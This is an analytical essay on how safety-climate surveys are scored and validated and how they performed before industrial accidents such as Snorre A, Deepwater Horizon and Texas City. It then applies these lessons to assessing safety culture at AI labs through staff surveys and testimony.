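To score NOSACQ-50, an analyst numbers the answers from 1 to 4 and reverses the scale for unfavourable items, so that strongly disagreeing with "Management accepts employees here taking risks" earns a 4. The analyst averages each person's answers within a dimension, then averages across the group. Hospitals more often report the percentage of answers that are favourable. Groups with the same average can have different favourable percentages. If ten nurses all choose the middle of a five-point scale, the average is 3 and the favourable share is zero. If five choose 2 and five choose 4, the average is still 3, but the favourable share is 50%.

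Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) point out in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* that researchers have established no threshold for a healthy score. A company can only compare its scores with those of other groups or with its own from earlier years.

The average also depends on who answered. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers almost always see the safety culture more favourably than the people they manage do. Suppose the managers at an AI lab would average 4.5 out of 5 and everyone else 3.5. If managers are 10% of staff but 40% of respondents, the lab will report 3.9, when the average across all staff would be 3.6. Publishing separate scores for managers and other staff would avoid this and show the size of the gap, which is also useful to know.

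Analysts must also decide which group a score should describe. Zohar and Luria treat company climate and work-group climate as separate but influencing each other, because a strict company can contain a lax team. NOSACQ-50 has only one set of items for "managers and supervisors", because the Nordic team feared that workers would struggle to tell the levels of management apart and that separate items would double or triple the length of this part of the questionnaire. Separate items would be worth the extra length at an AI lab, because a team leader decides how carefully people run a test, but executives usually decide whether a bad result delays the release.

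### Agreement, and the problem of a shared script

Safety climate is supposed to be a shared perception, so an average means little if members of a group disagree. The usual check is an index called *r*_wg, which compares the spread of a group's answers with the spread that random answering would produce:

*r*_wg = 1 − *s*² / σ²_E

Here *s*² is the variance of the group's answers to one item, and σ²_E is the variance expected if people chose every option equally often. For a scale with *A* options, σ²_E = (*A*² − 1)/12, which is 2 for a five-point scale. Suppose five engineers answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Their answers have a mean of 4 and a variance of 0.5, so *r*_wg = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Researchers conventionally treat values of about 0.70 or more as enough agreement to justify using the average.

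The index measures only agreement. Engineers who answered 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 would also get 0.75, though they think their lab is careless. The index also gives no information about why people agree. Staff might all say that safety comes first because they have watched managers postpone releases, or because they are repeating what the chief executive says at a weekly meeting, and *r*_wg would be the same in both cases.

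The formula makes the problem worse because it compares people's answers with an unrealistic model of random answering. Suppose nobody at a lab dares to choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and each person tosses a coin between 4 and 5. The variance of their answers is 0.25, so *r*_wg is 0.875, which looks like excellent agreement even though the answers contain no information. Replacing σ²_E with 0.25, the variance of the coin tosses, would reduce the index to zero, but the analyst would have to know in advance how strongly the script limits people's answers.

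Morrow and colleagues' survey of American nuclear plants, described below, seems to include a case of people repeating an expected answer. Respondents used a seven-point scale, for which σ²_E is 4. The three items on personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 with a standard deviation of 0.52, giving an *r*_wg of roughly 0.93 across the whole workforce. The items on management's commitment to safety averaged 5.07 with a standard deviation of 1.02, giving roughly 0.74. Personal responsibility had the highest agreement but was the worst predictor of plant performance. Nearly everyone endorses these items, so they cannot distinguish good plants from bad ones.

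Researchers therefore also calculate intraclass correlations to see whether groups differ. One of these, ICC(1), is roughly the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups. Kines and colleagues found values from 0.08 to 0.19 across 34 building sites, depending on the dimension, so people on the same site still disagreed a good deal. A company-wide script would push ICC(1) towards zero, because every team would give the same answers, but a low value could also mean that the teams really are alike.

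ICC(2) is the reliability of a group's average, and it rises with the number of respondents *k*:

ICC(2) = *k* · ICC(1) / [1 + (*k* − 1) · ICC(1)]

The nuclear survey had about 46 respondents per plant, and its published statistics imply an ICC(1) of about 0.06 and an ICC(2) of 0.73, just above the usual minimum of 0.70. A ten-person team at an AI lab with the same ICC(1) would have an ICC(2) of only about 0.37. Its average would be mostly noise, so a lab that ranks its small teams by safety climate will often be ranking them by chance. Even with an ICC(1) of 0.19, the highest among the building sites, ten respondents would give an ICC(2) of barely 0.70.

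### What scores predict about injuries

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled earlier studies of what affects workers' safety, including personality and working conditions. The group's safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. Morrow and colleagues report that the average correlation was −0.39 across six studies, after a correction for unreliable measurement. A better climate went with fewer injuries.

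If safety-climate scores and injury rates follow a normal distribution, a correlation of −0.39 between them means that, of two workplaces picked at random, the one with the better climate score will have the lower injury rate about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is useful for deciding where to send an inspector, but it would not justify declaring a particular workplace safe.

Many of the studies behind such averages compared a survey with earlier injuries, which may have shaped the answers. Beus and colleagues therefore analysed the two directions separately. Climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24 (11 results), and injuries predicted later climate with a correlation of −0.29 (ten results). So climate has some predictive validity, but less than a mixed average implies. At a correlation of −0.24, guessing that the one of two workplaces with the better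 climate score will have fewer later injuries would be right about 58% of the time.

The 11 results also varied a lot. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation in different settings could lie between −0.65 and +0.18, so in some workplaces climate might not predict injuries at all. Part of the variation came from how long researchers counted injuries after the survey. The relationship was weaker over longer periods, presumably because managers, equipment and the climate itself had changed. An AI lab can replace its main model and reorganize its safety team within months, so an annual survey could go out of date quickly.

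The correlation with later injuries also depended on what respondents rated. Perceptions of management's commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30, and this was the only dimension whose plausible range (−0.41 to −0.18) excluded zero. Perceptions of safety procedures and of safety communication each had a correlation of +0.19, meaning that workplaces with better ratings later had slightly more injuries. Each of these positive correlations comes from only four studies and could be chance. Even so, the results don't support judging a company by how highly its staff rate its procedures.

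Beus and colleagues also asked four experts to examine the questionnaires without knowing who had written them. Many contained items about things other than climate, especially how dangerous the job was. These items increased the correlation with past injuries, because people in dangerous jobs report more danger and get hurt more often. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries (2006)*, which covers 33 companies, makes a similar point about comparing industries. Loggers have more injuries than accountants whatever the safety climate, so researchers must adjust for how hazardous the work is before attributing differences in injuries to climate. Comparisons between AI labs would need the same adjustment, since a company that trains the most capable models has more opportunities for a dangerous failure than one that adapts older models.

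The largest of these reviews, *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011), covers working conditions more broadly and combines 203 samples totalling 186,440 people. It divides those conditions into demands, such as hazards and complexity, which wear people out, and resources, such as knowledge and autonomy, which engage them. The most damaging demand differed between industries, but a supportive environment explained the most variation in safety outcomes in every industry. This suggests that support from managers and colleagues matters in very different kinds of work, but it does not validate any particular questionnaire, because a supportive environment is a wider category than safety climate. In *Behaving safely under pressure*, a study of more than 6,000 Dutch health-care workers, Bronkhorst (2015) found that work pressure was directly linked to how safely they behaved, and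 that a good safety climate partly offset the harmful effects of job demands.

More recent work has not overturned these estimates. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019), a meta-analysis of the causes of safety climate, treats it as established that safety climate predicts safety outcomes, citing the reviews by Christian's and Beus's teams among others.

### Nuclear plants and gas leaks

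Worker injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of disaster, because a nuclear power station can have few injuries and a badly maintained reactor. Two studies have compared safety climate with failures that could lead to a major accident, which makes them more relevant to AI than studies of injuries.

Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the US nuclear regulator and an industry body, surveyed staff at 63 of the country's 65 nuclear sites in the summer of 2010. They invited a random sample at each site and received 2,876 usable responses, a response rate of 48%. They kept 60 of the original 110 items and compared each site's average score with its performance records for the same year and the next. With 63 sites, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.25 to be statistically significant.

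| Plant record | Correlation with survey score, same year | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns that people reported to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events due to human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
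| Accidents to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The overall score correlated significantly with six of the study's 11 performance measures in the same year, and with seven in the following year. Chance would produce about one significant correlation among the 22 tested across both years. The performance records came from regulators, inspectors and plant equipment, so respondents' mood could not have influenced both the survey score and the performance measures. Staff accidents, one of the most common outcomes in earlier research, were the only measure that did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year.

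The most informative items concerned what the researchers called a questioning attitude, for example whether staff "promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety". The regulator received more complaints about plants that scored low on these items, both in the same year (−0.41) and the next (−0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that people take their concerns outside the plant when they have lost confidence in how it handles them.

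The study did not test whether the survey added anything to a plant's earlier record, which is an important gap. A plant that had run badly for years would have had gloomy staff in 2010 and poor results in both years, so a regulator who already knew its history might have learned little from the questionnaire.

*Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (Kongsvik and colleagues, 2011), a study by Norwegian researchers, compared survey answers from 2,188 people at one company with the number of oil and gas leaks on its 28 offshore installations. Such leaks can start a major accident if they ignite. Installations with worse climate scores had more leaks in the 12 months after the survey, and climate explained more of the differences in leaks between installations than technical indicators did. The installations with worse scores had also had more leaks in the 12 months before the survey. The score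 was therefore both a leading and a lagging indicator, and the study cannot show how much of the link with later leaks came from workers remembering recent ones.

The experiment by Zohar and Polachek, described in the first section, gives better evidence that climate is a cause. Feedback to supervisors improved both climate scores and the results of independent safety audits. The feedback came from seven to nine workers per supervisor, who reported on their most recent conversation with that supervisor. Similar questions about specific events would suit an AI lab.

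### Errors that inflate the evidence, and errors that hide it

In many studies, the same people rate the climate and report the outcome. A loyal employee may say that managers care about safety and that he never breaks the rules, while a resentful one says the opposite. Their answers will correlate even if they are inaccurate. The meta-analyses that Morrow and colleagues summarize found correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 between climate and workers' own reports of safe behaviour, but only 0.22 to 0.39 in magnitude between climate and accidents or injuries. Part of the difference is probably real, because climate affects behaviour more directly than it affects accidents, but part may come from asking the same people about both climate and behaviour.

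The original validation of NOSACQ-50 compared climate scores with workers' own accounts of their motivation and rule-breaking, which Kines and colleagues acknowledge probably inflated the correlations. They also averaged the answers by building site, which cancels out differences between loyal and resentful individuals but would not correct for stock answers shared by everyone on a site. Zohar and Polachek's trial gives another reason for caution, since workers in the control group also reported a change in their safety behaviour, although their supervisors had received no feedback and their audit scores had not changed.

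A simple remedy is to split each team at random, so that half rates the climate and the other half reports how often people skip tests. One person's mood then can't affect both measures, though a script shared by the whole team still would. Records that staff do not write themselves are even better.

Official injury counts avoid the problem of having the same respondents report both safety climate and injuries but, as the first section noted, they miss many injuries. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared official injury logs with medical records for 38 contractors on a large American construction site. Contractors with a poor safety climate failed to log 81% of the injuries they should have reported, compared with 47% for those with a good climate.

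Gaps of that size can reverse a comparison. Suppose a firm with a poor climate has ten injuries per 100 workers and logs 19% of them, while a firm with a good climate has six and logs 53%. The official rates are 1.9 and 3.2, so the more dangerous firm looks safer. Under-reporting therefore tends to make questionnaires look worse than they are, while relying on the same respondents makes them look better. Nobody can say in general which error is larger, so the nuclear study's reactor shutdowns are valuable evidence because they are very hard to leave out of the records.

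### Using the method at an AI lab

The most useful items for an AI lab cover trade-offs, speaking up and management's response to bad news. Staff can observe all three, and management's commitment to safety has been the best predictor of injuries. The items would need rewording, and each should be paired with a record that an assessor can compare with the answers.

| Subject | Possible item for an AI lab | Record to compare it with |
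|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs | "Management accepts unfinished safety tests when a release date is close" | Dates on which tests finished and models went out |
| Speaking up | "People here keep safety concerns to themselves to protect their careers" | Concerns that staff raised internally, and those they took outside |
| Management's response | "When a test finds a serious problem, management changes its plans" | Minutes of release decisions |

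A rise in internal reports may mean that the lab has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to speak up. The nuclear results suggest tracking how many concerns people take to outsiders, although confidentiality agreements could keep that number low even at a lab where people have many concerns.

Surveys should leave out items that everybody endorses. "I take AI safety seriously" would probably get near-perfect agreement and predict little, like the nuclear item on personal responsibility. The Nordic team checked whether people in different countries read each item in the same way, and dropped nine management items that failed. The same check is worth running on a lab's research, product and security staff, because a phrase such as "safety problem" may mean a jailbreak to one team, a biased answer to another and a loss of control to a third.

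Existing benchmarks would help little. An average from construction and manufacturing workers cannot show what score a careful AI lab should get, and items about tidiness or near-miss accidents have no obvious equivalent there. Injury counts cannot serve as the outcome either, because a dangerous model seldom hurts the people who built it. Factory workers also revise their opinions after injuries, as Beus and colleagues found when climate scores fell after accidents. Without such events, staff at an AI lab could go on believing for years that their safeguards worked.

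The shortage of comparable organizations is harder to overcome. Morrow and colleagues describe an earlier study of 13 offshore installations in which most correlations were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. There are about as many frontier AI developers. With 13 organizations, a correlation must exceed 0.55 to be significant, which is stronger than any correlation between safety climate and later performance in the nuclear study.

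A large lab could compare its own teams instead, using frequent minor failures as the outcome. Nuclear researchers similarly count shutdowns because meltdowns are so rare. Forty teams would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.31, if each had enough respondents for a reliable average. The lab could then learn whether teams with low scores leave more tests unfinished or take longer to fix known flaws. But the comparison would miss problems that affect every team equally, such as a chief executive who overrules all teams' objections to a release.

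## Accidents that safety surveys did not foresee

A correlation across dozens of workplaces is little help in judging how a survey will perform at a workplace heading for disaster. A few organizations measured their safety culture shortly before a serious accident, and investigators examined the same culture afterwards. Some of these surveys had the wrong questions or went to the wrong people, which a better design could fix. In others, staff may have given untrue answers, which calls for stronger protection for respondents or evidence that doesn't come from staff. In still others, managers failed to act on clear warnings in the results, so a better questionnaire would not have helped.

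### The Snorre A blowout

The Norwegian company Statoil (now Equinor) took over Snorre A, an oil and gas platform in the northern North Sea, in January 2003. Researchers surveyed the platform's safety culture that year. On 28 November 2004, workers were pulling tubing out of a damaged well so that they could reuse part of the well, and the movement sucked up gas from below, which escaped through the seabed under the platform. Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A*, an account from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, reports that helicopters evacuated all but 35 of the 216 people on board. Those who stayed pumped heavy mud into the well and regained control the next morning. Norway's petroleum safety regulator concluded that luck had prevented a major accident.

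The regulator's investigators found 28 breaches of the rules, including poor risk assessments, too little involvement by managers and missing safety barriers in the well. Statoil also commissioned a deeper study of the causes with a university research unit. Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) reports the study's findings that responsibilities were unclear, staff did not understand risky operations well enough, and the organization had not done enough to welcome professional objections and critical questions.

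In *Assessing safety culture*, a book chapter on the same case as the 2009 paper *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?*, Stian Antonsen compared the 2003 survey with the two investigations and found that the survey did not match them. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes the relationship Antonsen found as inverse, because the survey was reassuring where the investigators were critical. Antonsen thought it sensible to believe the investigators, because they had worked more thoroughly and because an organization that has just had a serious incident badly wants to know why it happened.

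One likely reason for the mismatch is that 21 of the 28 breaches happened on land, while engineers were planning the work, and only seven on the platform. A crew member could truthfully report that colleagues on the platform welcomed questions, but not know how planners on land had treated objections to the well design. An AI lab would repeat this mistake if it surveyed the engineers who run safety tests and left out the executives and product managers who set release dates.

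The survey may also have missed the danger because of its format. Respondents answered on a five-point scale, which showed how strongly they agreed but left them no room to explain. After the blowout the platform's chief safety delegate, Anders Lothe, compared Snorre A to a supercharged car with the accelerator right down and too little maintenance, and blamed its previous owners as well as Statoil. An interviewer might have heard something like this in 2003, but in a questionnaire Lothe's answers would have counted for no more than anyone else's. People may also answer untruthfully in a workplace where objections are unwelcome.

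One missed accident is weak evidence against safety surveys. Trond Kongsvik, who wrote up the Snorre A survey, later led the study of 28 installations in which worse climate scores were associated with more gas leaks. With a moderate correlation, surveys can still miss many individual accidents, which also depend partly on chance. But Antonsen's result is stronger evidence against the survey than a missed accident would be, because the survey and the investigations described different cultures.

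### A survey with better questions

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues had a chance to test whether more concrete questions would do better. In September 2013 they surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. For each of 28 items, respondents read five descriptions of working life, in random order, and picked the one most like their own squadron. The descriptions matched five levels of maturity, from "pathological" to "generative", but the researchers worded them neutrally to hide which was considered best. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing.

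The respondents had described a mature culture. When asked who could make judgements about safety, 87% chose the answer that every employee has the authority to make them and act on them. Half said that sharing mistakes was standard practice, and 73% said that watching each other for stress and fatigue was a regular part of the job. The accident investigators, however, described a crew who became distracted and irritated after a disagreement with the marshaller directing them, and who carried on without a marshaller. The co-pilot and the pilot in command both saw the light post but did not discuss it.

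The paper concludes that the survey predicted the accident inversely, because qualities it had rated highly were found among the causes. That conclusion is too strong. The researchers had to match each of the investigators' findings to a maturity level, and some of the matches are odd. For example, the co-pilot did not see the post as a risk, and they coded this as highly developed empowerment, which contributed to the finding that empowerment caused the accident. Also, only 31 of the squadron's 76 members replied, so the 87% could correspond to anything from 36% to 95% of the whole squadron.

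The survey also gave some warning, since 39% of respondents said that nothing changes after someone files a safety report, more than chose any other answer. The investigators later noted that another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years before. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues concede that the findings of the survey and the investigation partly matched on this point.

Even if these objections are right, there is still a gap between how squadron members described their habits and how one crew behaved under pressure. That gap could have appeared without anyone lying, because people who sincerely believe they always speak up may still stay silent when a problem looks minor. Observing crews at work might have revealed this.

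### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Transocean owned the rig, and BP was leasing it to drill a well. Five weeks before the explosion, two inspectors from Lloyd's Register had spent several days on board reviewing the rig's safety culture. According to Parker Waichman, a law firm, they ran focus groups and interviewed at least 40 Transocean workers. Transocean had ordered the review, which covered four rigs and its Houston headquarters, after a run of serious accidents and near misses.

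The New York Times obtained the confidential results and published parts of them that July. Workers said they often saw unsafe behaviour on the rig. According to an extract republished by the Society of Environmental Journalists, some said equipment was unreliable because drilling took precedence over planned maintenance, and one pointed out that the nine-year-old rig had never been in dry dock. Energy Voice reported that about 54% of the Deepwater Horizon's workers feared reprisals for reporting problems, compared with 43% across all four rigs. Nearly 40% of those interviewed on the four rigs said the company usually investigated problems to assign blame.

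Yet a summary of the review that Transocean released rated the rig's overall safety management as "relatively strong" and noted that workers thought well of the managers on board. According to a passage quoted in Eblin Group's *Fear Kills*, almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action, provided the rig could solve the problem by itself. The company onshore decided maintenance schedules and time in dry dock. The favourable overall rating therefore combined good relations on the rig with a serious complaint about headquarters, and an executive who read only the summary would have missed the complaint.

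This survey asked good questions, and many workers answered frankly despite their fear. The failure came afterwards. Transocean had only five weeks to act, but it had already received a similar warning. SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reports that British safety inspectors visited four of the company's North Sea rigs in 2009 and praised its training, but found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance" that could compromise safety. Time (2010) dates this warning to two months before the explosion.

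Even a prompt response might not have prevented the blowout. BP had designed the well, and only 79 of the 126 people aboard that day worked for Transocean. The inspectors could learn little from their interviews about how BP's onshore engineers weighed cost against risk, much as the Snorre A survey could provide little information about the planners on land.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The refinery's good injury rate had reassured BP. An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable at its American refineries.

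Process safety means keeping dangerous materials contained, which depends on sound pipes, working alarms and people who understand the plant. As at nuclear plants, injury rates are a poor guide to it, because handrails and gloves prevent falls and cuts but don't stop a pressure vessel from corroding. Transocean's injury record on the Deepwater Horizon was misleading in this way. A spokesperson quoted in Aubrey Daniels' *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety* said the rig had gone seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. An AI lab would make the same mistake if it cited a fall in offensive chatbot answers as evidence that its most capable models were under control.

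BP also had a better measure, a safety-culture study that the refinery's manager had commissioned from a consultancy, the Telos Group. The consultants surveyed more than 1,000 people and interviewed over 100. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation, they reported in January 2005, two months before the explosion, that workers had an exceptional fear of catastrophic accidents and that production pressure came ahead of safety.

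BP's injury figures measured the wrong thing. Its culture survey did measure the right thing, but BP did not act on the warning in time. That second failure calls for a rule about responding to results, not for better survey methods. Someone who controls the budget should have to answer a bad result by a fixed date, and people outside the site, such as the board or a regulator, should also see the result.

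### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives later released an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when the MAX was being certified. It covered employees whom Boeing had authorized to check designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates much of this work to manufacturers. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The respondents did not all work on the MAX, so the survey cannot show that pressure caused its design faults.

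Congress then required the FAA to convene a panel of outside experts, which reported in February 2024, a few weeks after a section of fuselage blew out of another MAX in flight. The panel had read company documents and survey results and interviewed staff at several sites. It described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing's safety procedures followed international guidance but did not ensure that employees understood their part in them. The company had reorganized the unit that works on the FAA's behalf, aiming to protect its members from interference, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate against them through salary and furlough decisions.

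Boeing's executives may well have believed their own account. An assessor who interviewed only executives and read only procedures would have formed a good impression. The 2016 survey had asked people who knew what was happening, but its warning, like the one at Texas City, led to too little change.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

Nuclear regulators no longer rely on a questionnaire alone to assess safety culture. IAEA guidance recommends five sources of evidence: documents, a survey, individual interviews, focus groups and direct observation of work and meetings. Assessors first describe the culture without judging it, then compare the description with a standard. When a US plant's performance drops to the lowest category in which it may keep running, the regulator expects the plant to commission a safety-culture assessment from outsiders and has its inspectors check the result.

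Each source is useful mainly for testing the others. Suppose 85% of a lab's staff agree that "management welcomes bad news". An assessor could ask interviewees when somebody last delivered bad news, read the minutes of that meeting, and sit in on the next one. If nobody can name an occasion, either staff were repeating an official line or there was no bad news to deliver. Observation can mislead too, because people behave better when an assessor is in the room.

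The IAEA also advises regulators not to write detailed rules about culture. *Regulating the Intangible* (Antonsen, Nilsen and Almklov, 2017) reports that the agency prefers a general requirement on a plant's management system, followed by continuing dialogue. The paper adds that some researchers want regulators to avoid culture altogether and stick to rules.

There is little evidence that combined assessments work better. Antonsen, Nilsen and Almklov found few empirical studies of whether regulators can influence safety culture at all. A report for Sweden's nuclear regulator, SSM (2009), on assessments that organizations carry out before any notable incident, accepts that there is no easy step-by-step method. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, describes a study of Norway's rail administration in which questionnaires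 and interviews gave different results, and argues that questionnaires alone are insufficient. Either method alone would therefore have missed something, but without an independent outcome nobody can say which was closer to the truth. Rolfsen also worked for a consultancy, which had an interest in more elaborate assessments.

It is cheaper to run a survey regularly and investigate when the scores change. *RNNP*, a study by Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, found in 2017 that workers' ratings of safety culture had worsened, although indicators of major-accident risk were improving. Havtil followed up with interviews, in which employees worried that recent changes had unintentionally increased risk. It treated the bad score as a reason to ask more questions, and a survey score can't justify much more than that.

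The accidents provide some evidence for combining methods. At Snorre A and in the Dutch squadron, the assessments relied on questionnaires, and their overall results were reassuring. At Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon, outsiders also talked to workers at length and reported alarming findings. Four cases are far too few to prove anything, and the outsiders visited places where staff were already frightened, which probably made problems easier to find.

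These cases also all ended in accidents, so they don't show how often an assessment gives a bad rating to places that never have one. The Lloyd's Register review found widespread fear of reprisals across four rigs, only one of which blew up. Suppose one plant in 100 will have a major accident within a year, and an assessment gives bad ratings to 80% of those plants and to 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 plants, it would give bad ratings to eight of the ten that will have an accident and to 198 others. A researcher who studied only the ten accidents would be impressed, but only about 4% of the bad ratings would be followed by an accident. Many of the other 198 plants might be careless and lucky, so inspecting them could still be worthwhile, but shutting them down on that evidence would be hard to justify.

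### The hindsight objection

After an accident, investigators look for what was wrong, and in any large organization they will find something. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, observe that investigators of accidents as different as a space shuttle's loss and the Deepwater Horizon blowout have often blamed a culture that put too little weight on safety compared with goals such as efficiency. If investigators would reach this verdict after any accident, their findings cannot show that an earlier survey was wrong.

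*‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik, 2015) shows how the reasoning can become circular. It analyses Norwegian offshore investigations, though not the one into Snorre A. In a report on a worker crushed between two containers in 2002, the investigators took widespread rule-breaking as a sign of poor culture, then listed culture among the causes of the rule-breaking. Ten years later, a team investigating a gas leak considered using the concept of culture but chose another term. Whether a report named culture as a cause therefore depended partly on the terms the investigators chose.

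The same action can also look wise or reckless depending on how it ends. On Snorre A, the managers restarted the main generators to power the mud pumps, knowing that this might ignite the gas. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) credits the crew's imagination with saving the platform. If the gas had caught fire, an investigator would probably have listed the restart among the causes. The Dutch helicopter crew had turned down the parking place they were offered because they thought it was too small to be safe. If the rotor had cleared the light post, their refusal would have been a good example of putting safety first.

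The objection is serious, but it applies more to judgements of atmosphere, such as the finding that critical questions were unwelcome at Snorre A, than to breaches that documents can confirm. People's memories change once they know the outcome. Documents can show that a plan lacked a required well barrier whether or not gas escaped, and the earliest breach at Snorre A dated from more than a year before the blowout.

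The Telos report, the Lloyd's Register interviews, the British inspection and Boeing's 2016 survey all came before the accidents they seem to foreshadow. Hindsight led journalists and investigators to look for these documents, but it cannot have influenced what workers told the assessors.

People who know about an accident do not always find a bad culture elsewhere in the company. The Baker panel examined all five of BP's US refineries after Texas City and judged that one, Cherry Point, had a very open and trusting environment. Statoil reviewed other parts of its organization after the Snorre A blowout and, according to Equinor, found no similar weaknesses. That review may have been too generous. In May 2010 Statoil had a serious well incident on another field, Gullfaks, and the regulator ordered further studies. One of them, IRIS (2011), was meant to explain why the measures taken after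 Snorre A had not had the desired effect there.

In a fairer test, assessors would judge interview transcripts and meeting minutes from several organizations, all dated before any accident, without knowing which organization later had one. AI labs could make such a test possible by keeping dated records of safety objections and release decisions now.

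## What AI lab staff have said in surveys, letters and resignations

Most public evidence about safety culture at AI labs comes from employees who chose to answer outside surveys, talk to government contractors or journalists, sign letters, or resign in public. Researchers who surveyed nuclear plants knew how many people they had asked and how many had refused, but nobody knows this for most testimony from labs. The value of that testimony depends on who had the chance to speak, who did, and what they risked, since a statement that endangers someone's job is harder to dismiss than one that pleases their employer.

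### An outside survey of six labs

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for legal protection for AI employees, opened its 2026 survey to anyone working at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional second part takes ten. AIWI asks what concerns staff might raise, what stops them, how their lab evaluates concerns and which reporting channels they know about. It has promised to publish a report.

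AIWI tells respondents to use a personal device and a private network. It says it records no IP addresses or cookies, and it stores any contact details separately from the answers. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey's structure and questions. However, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. There may be an innocent explanation, such as timing data that identifies nobody, but software engineers are likely to notice the discrepancy and trust the survey less.

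AIWI has no staff list, so it cannot give each employee a single-use code and has to check in other ways that respondents are genuine. It first considers how it recruited each person. It also looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and removes responses that contradict themselves. The trivial questions should stop a casual prankster, but probably not a former employee or someone with a friend at the lab. An angry employee might also answer twice from two devices, which is hard to detect without cookies or IP addresses. AIWI could ease these doubts by reporting how many responses it removed and why.

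AIWI also promises not to compare or rank companies, and tells staff that their answers therefore cannot help or hurt their employer. This weakens the motives to flatter a lab or take revenge on it, but removes neither, because an alarming result for the whole industry could still lower the value of everyone's shares. The promise also means that the public will not learn which lab has the worst problems, although a ranking based on a few hundred responses would mostly reflect chance.

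The people most likely to respond are those who have heard of a whistleblowing group and trust it, and many of them will already have a concern. If 250 of Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees answered and 60% of them said they were afraid to raise concerns, the true share across the company could be anywhere from 3% to 98%. The survey is better suited to finding out what happens after people raise concerns. If 40 respondents had reported a problem internally and 30 of them never got a reply, their lab would have something to investigate, even if those 40 were unrepresentative.

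### Government interviews and a marketing poll

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes an earlier report that used interviews to collect insiders' views. The company Gladstone AI wrote the report for the US State Department and interviewed more than 200 experts for it, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. That total also includes people from outside the labs, and the published excerpts don't identify the speakers or their companies.

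One person worried that a lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab could not contain the kind of system it expected to build soon. According to Gladstone, many technical staff privately believed their labs' security could not withstand a sustained theft attempt by a sophisticated attacker. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was gaming its safety evaluations. An inspector with access to the test records could have checked that claim.

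Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, described the project as "a de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organizations would avoid catastrophe. Such a project mainly attracts worried people, so the interviews show that some staff had serious concerns in early 2024, but not how many. The labs have since replaced the models those people were discussing.

Harris also said that many of the people who shared concerns were struggling with the fact that they would likely lose influence over future decisions if they went public. A survey with questions only about fear of retaliation could miss this motive, because an employee who feels secure in her job might still keep quiet to preserve her influence.

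*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept a concern to themselves in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

"AI workers" can mean anyone from a researcher at a frontier lab to a developer who adds a chatbot to a shop's website. To apply the 82% to frontier labs, a reader would need to know how many respondents worked at one, how Movchan found them and how it verified their jobs. Frontier lab researchers are scarce and well paid, so if Movchan recruited from an ordinary commercial survey panel, it probably reached very few of them.

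The question was also broader than the headline. It covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so an engineer who said nothing when a colleague exaggerated a product's accuracy would count. A single occasion was enough, however minor the concern, and most people who have worked in an office for a few years could probably recall one.

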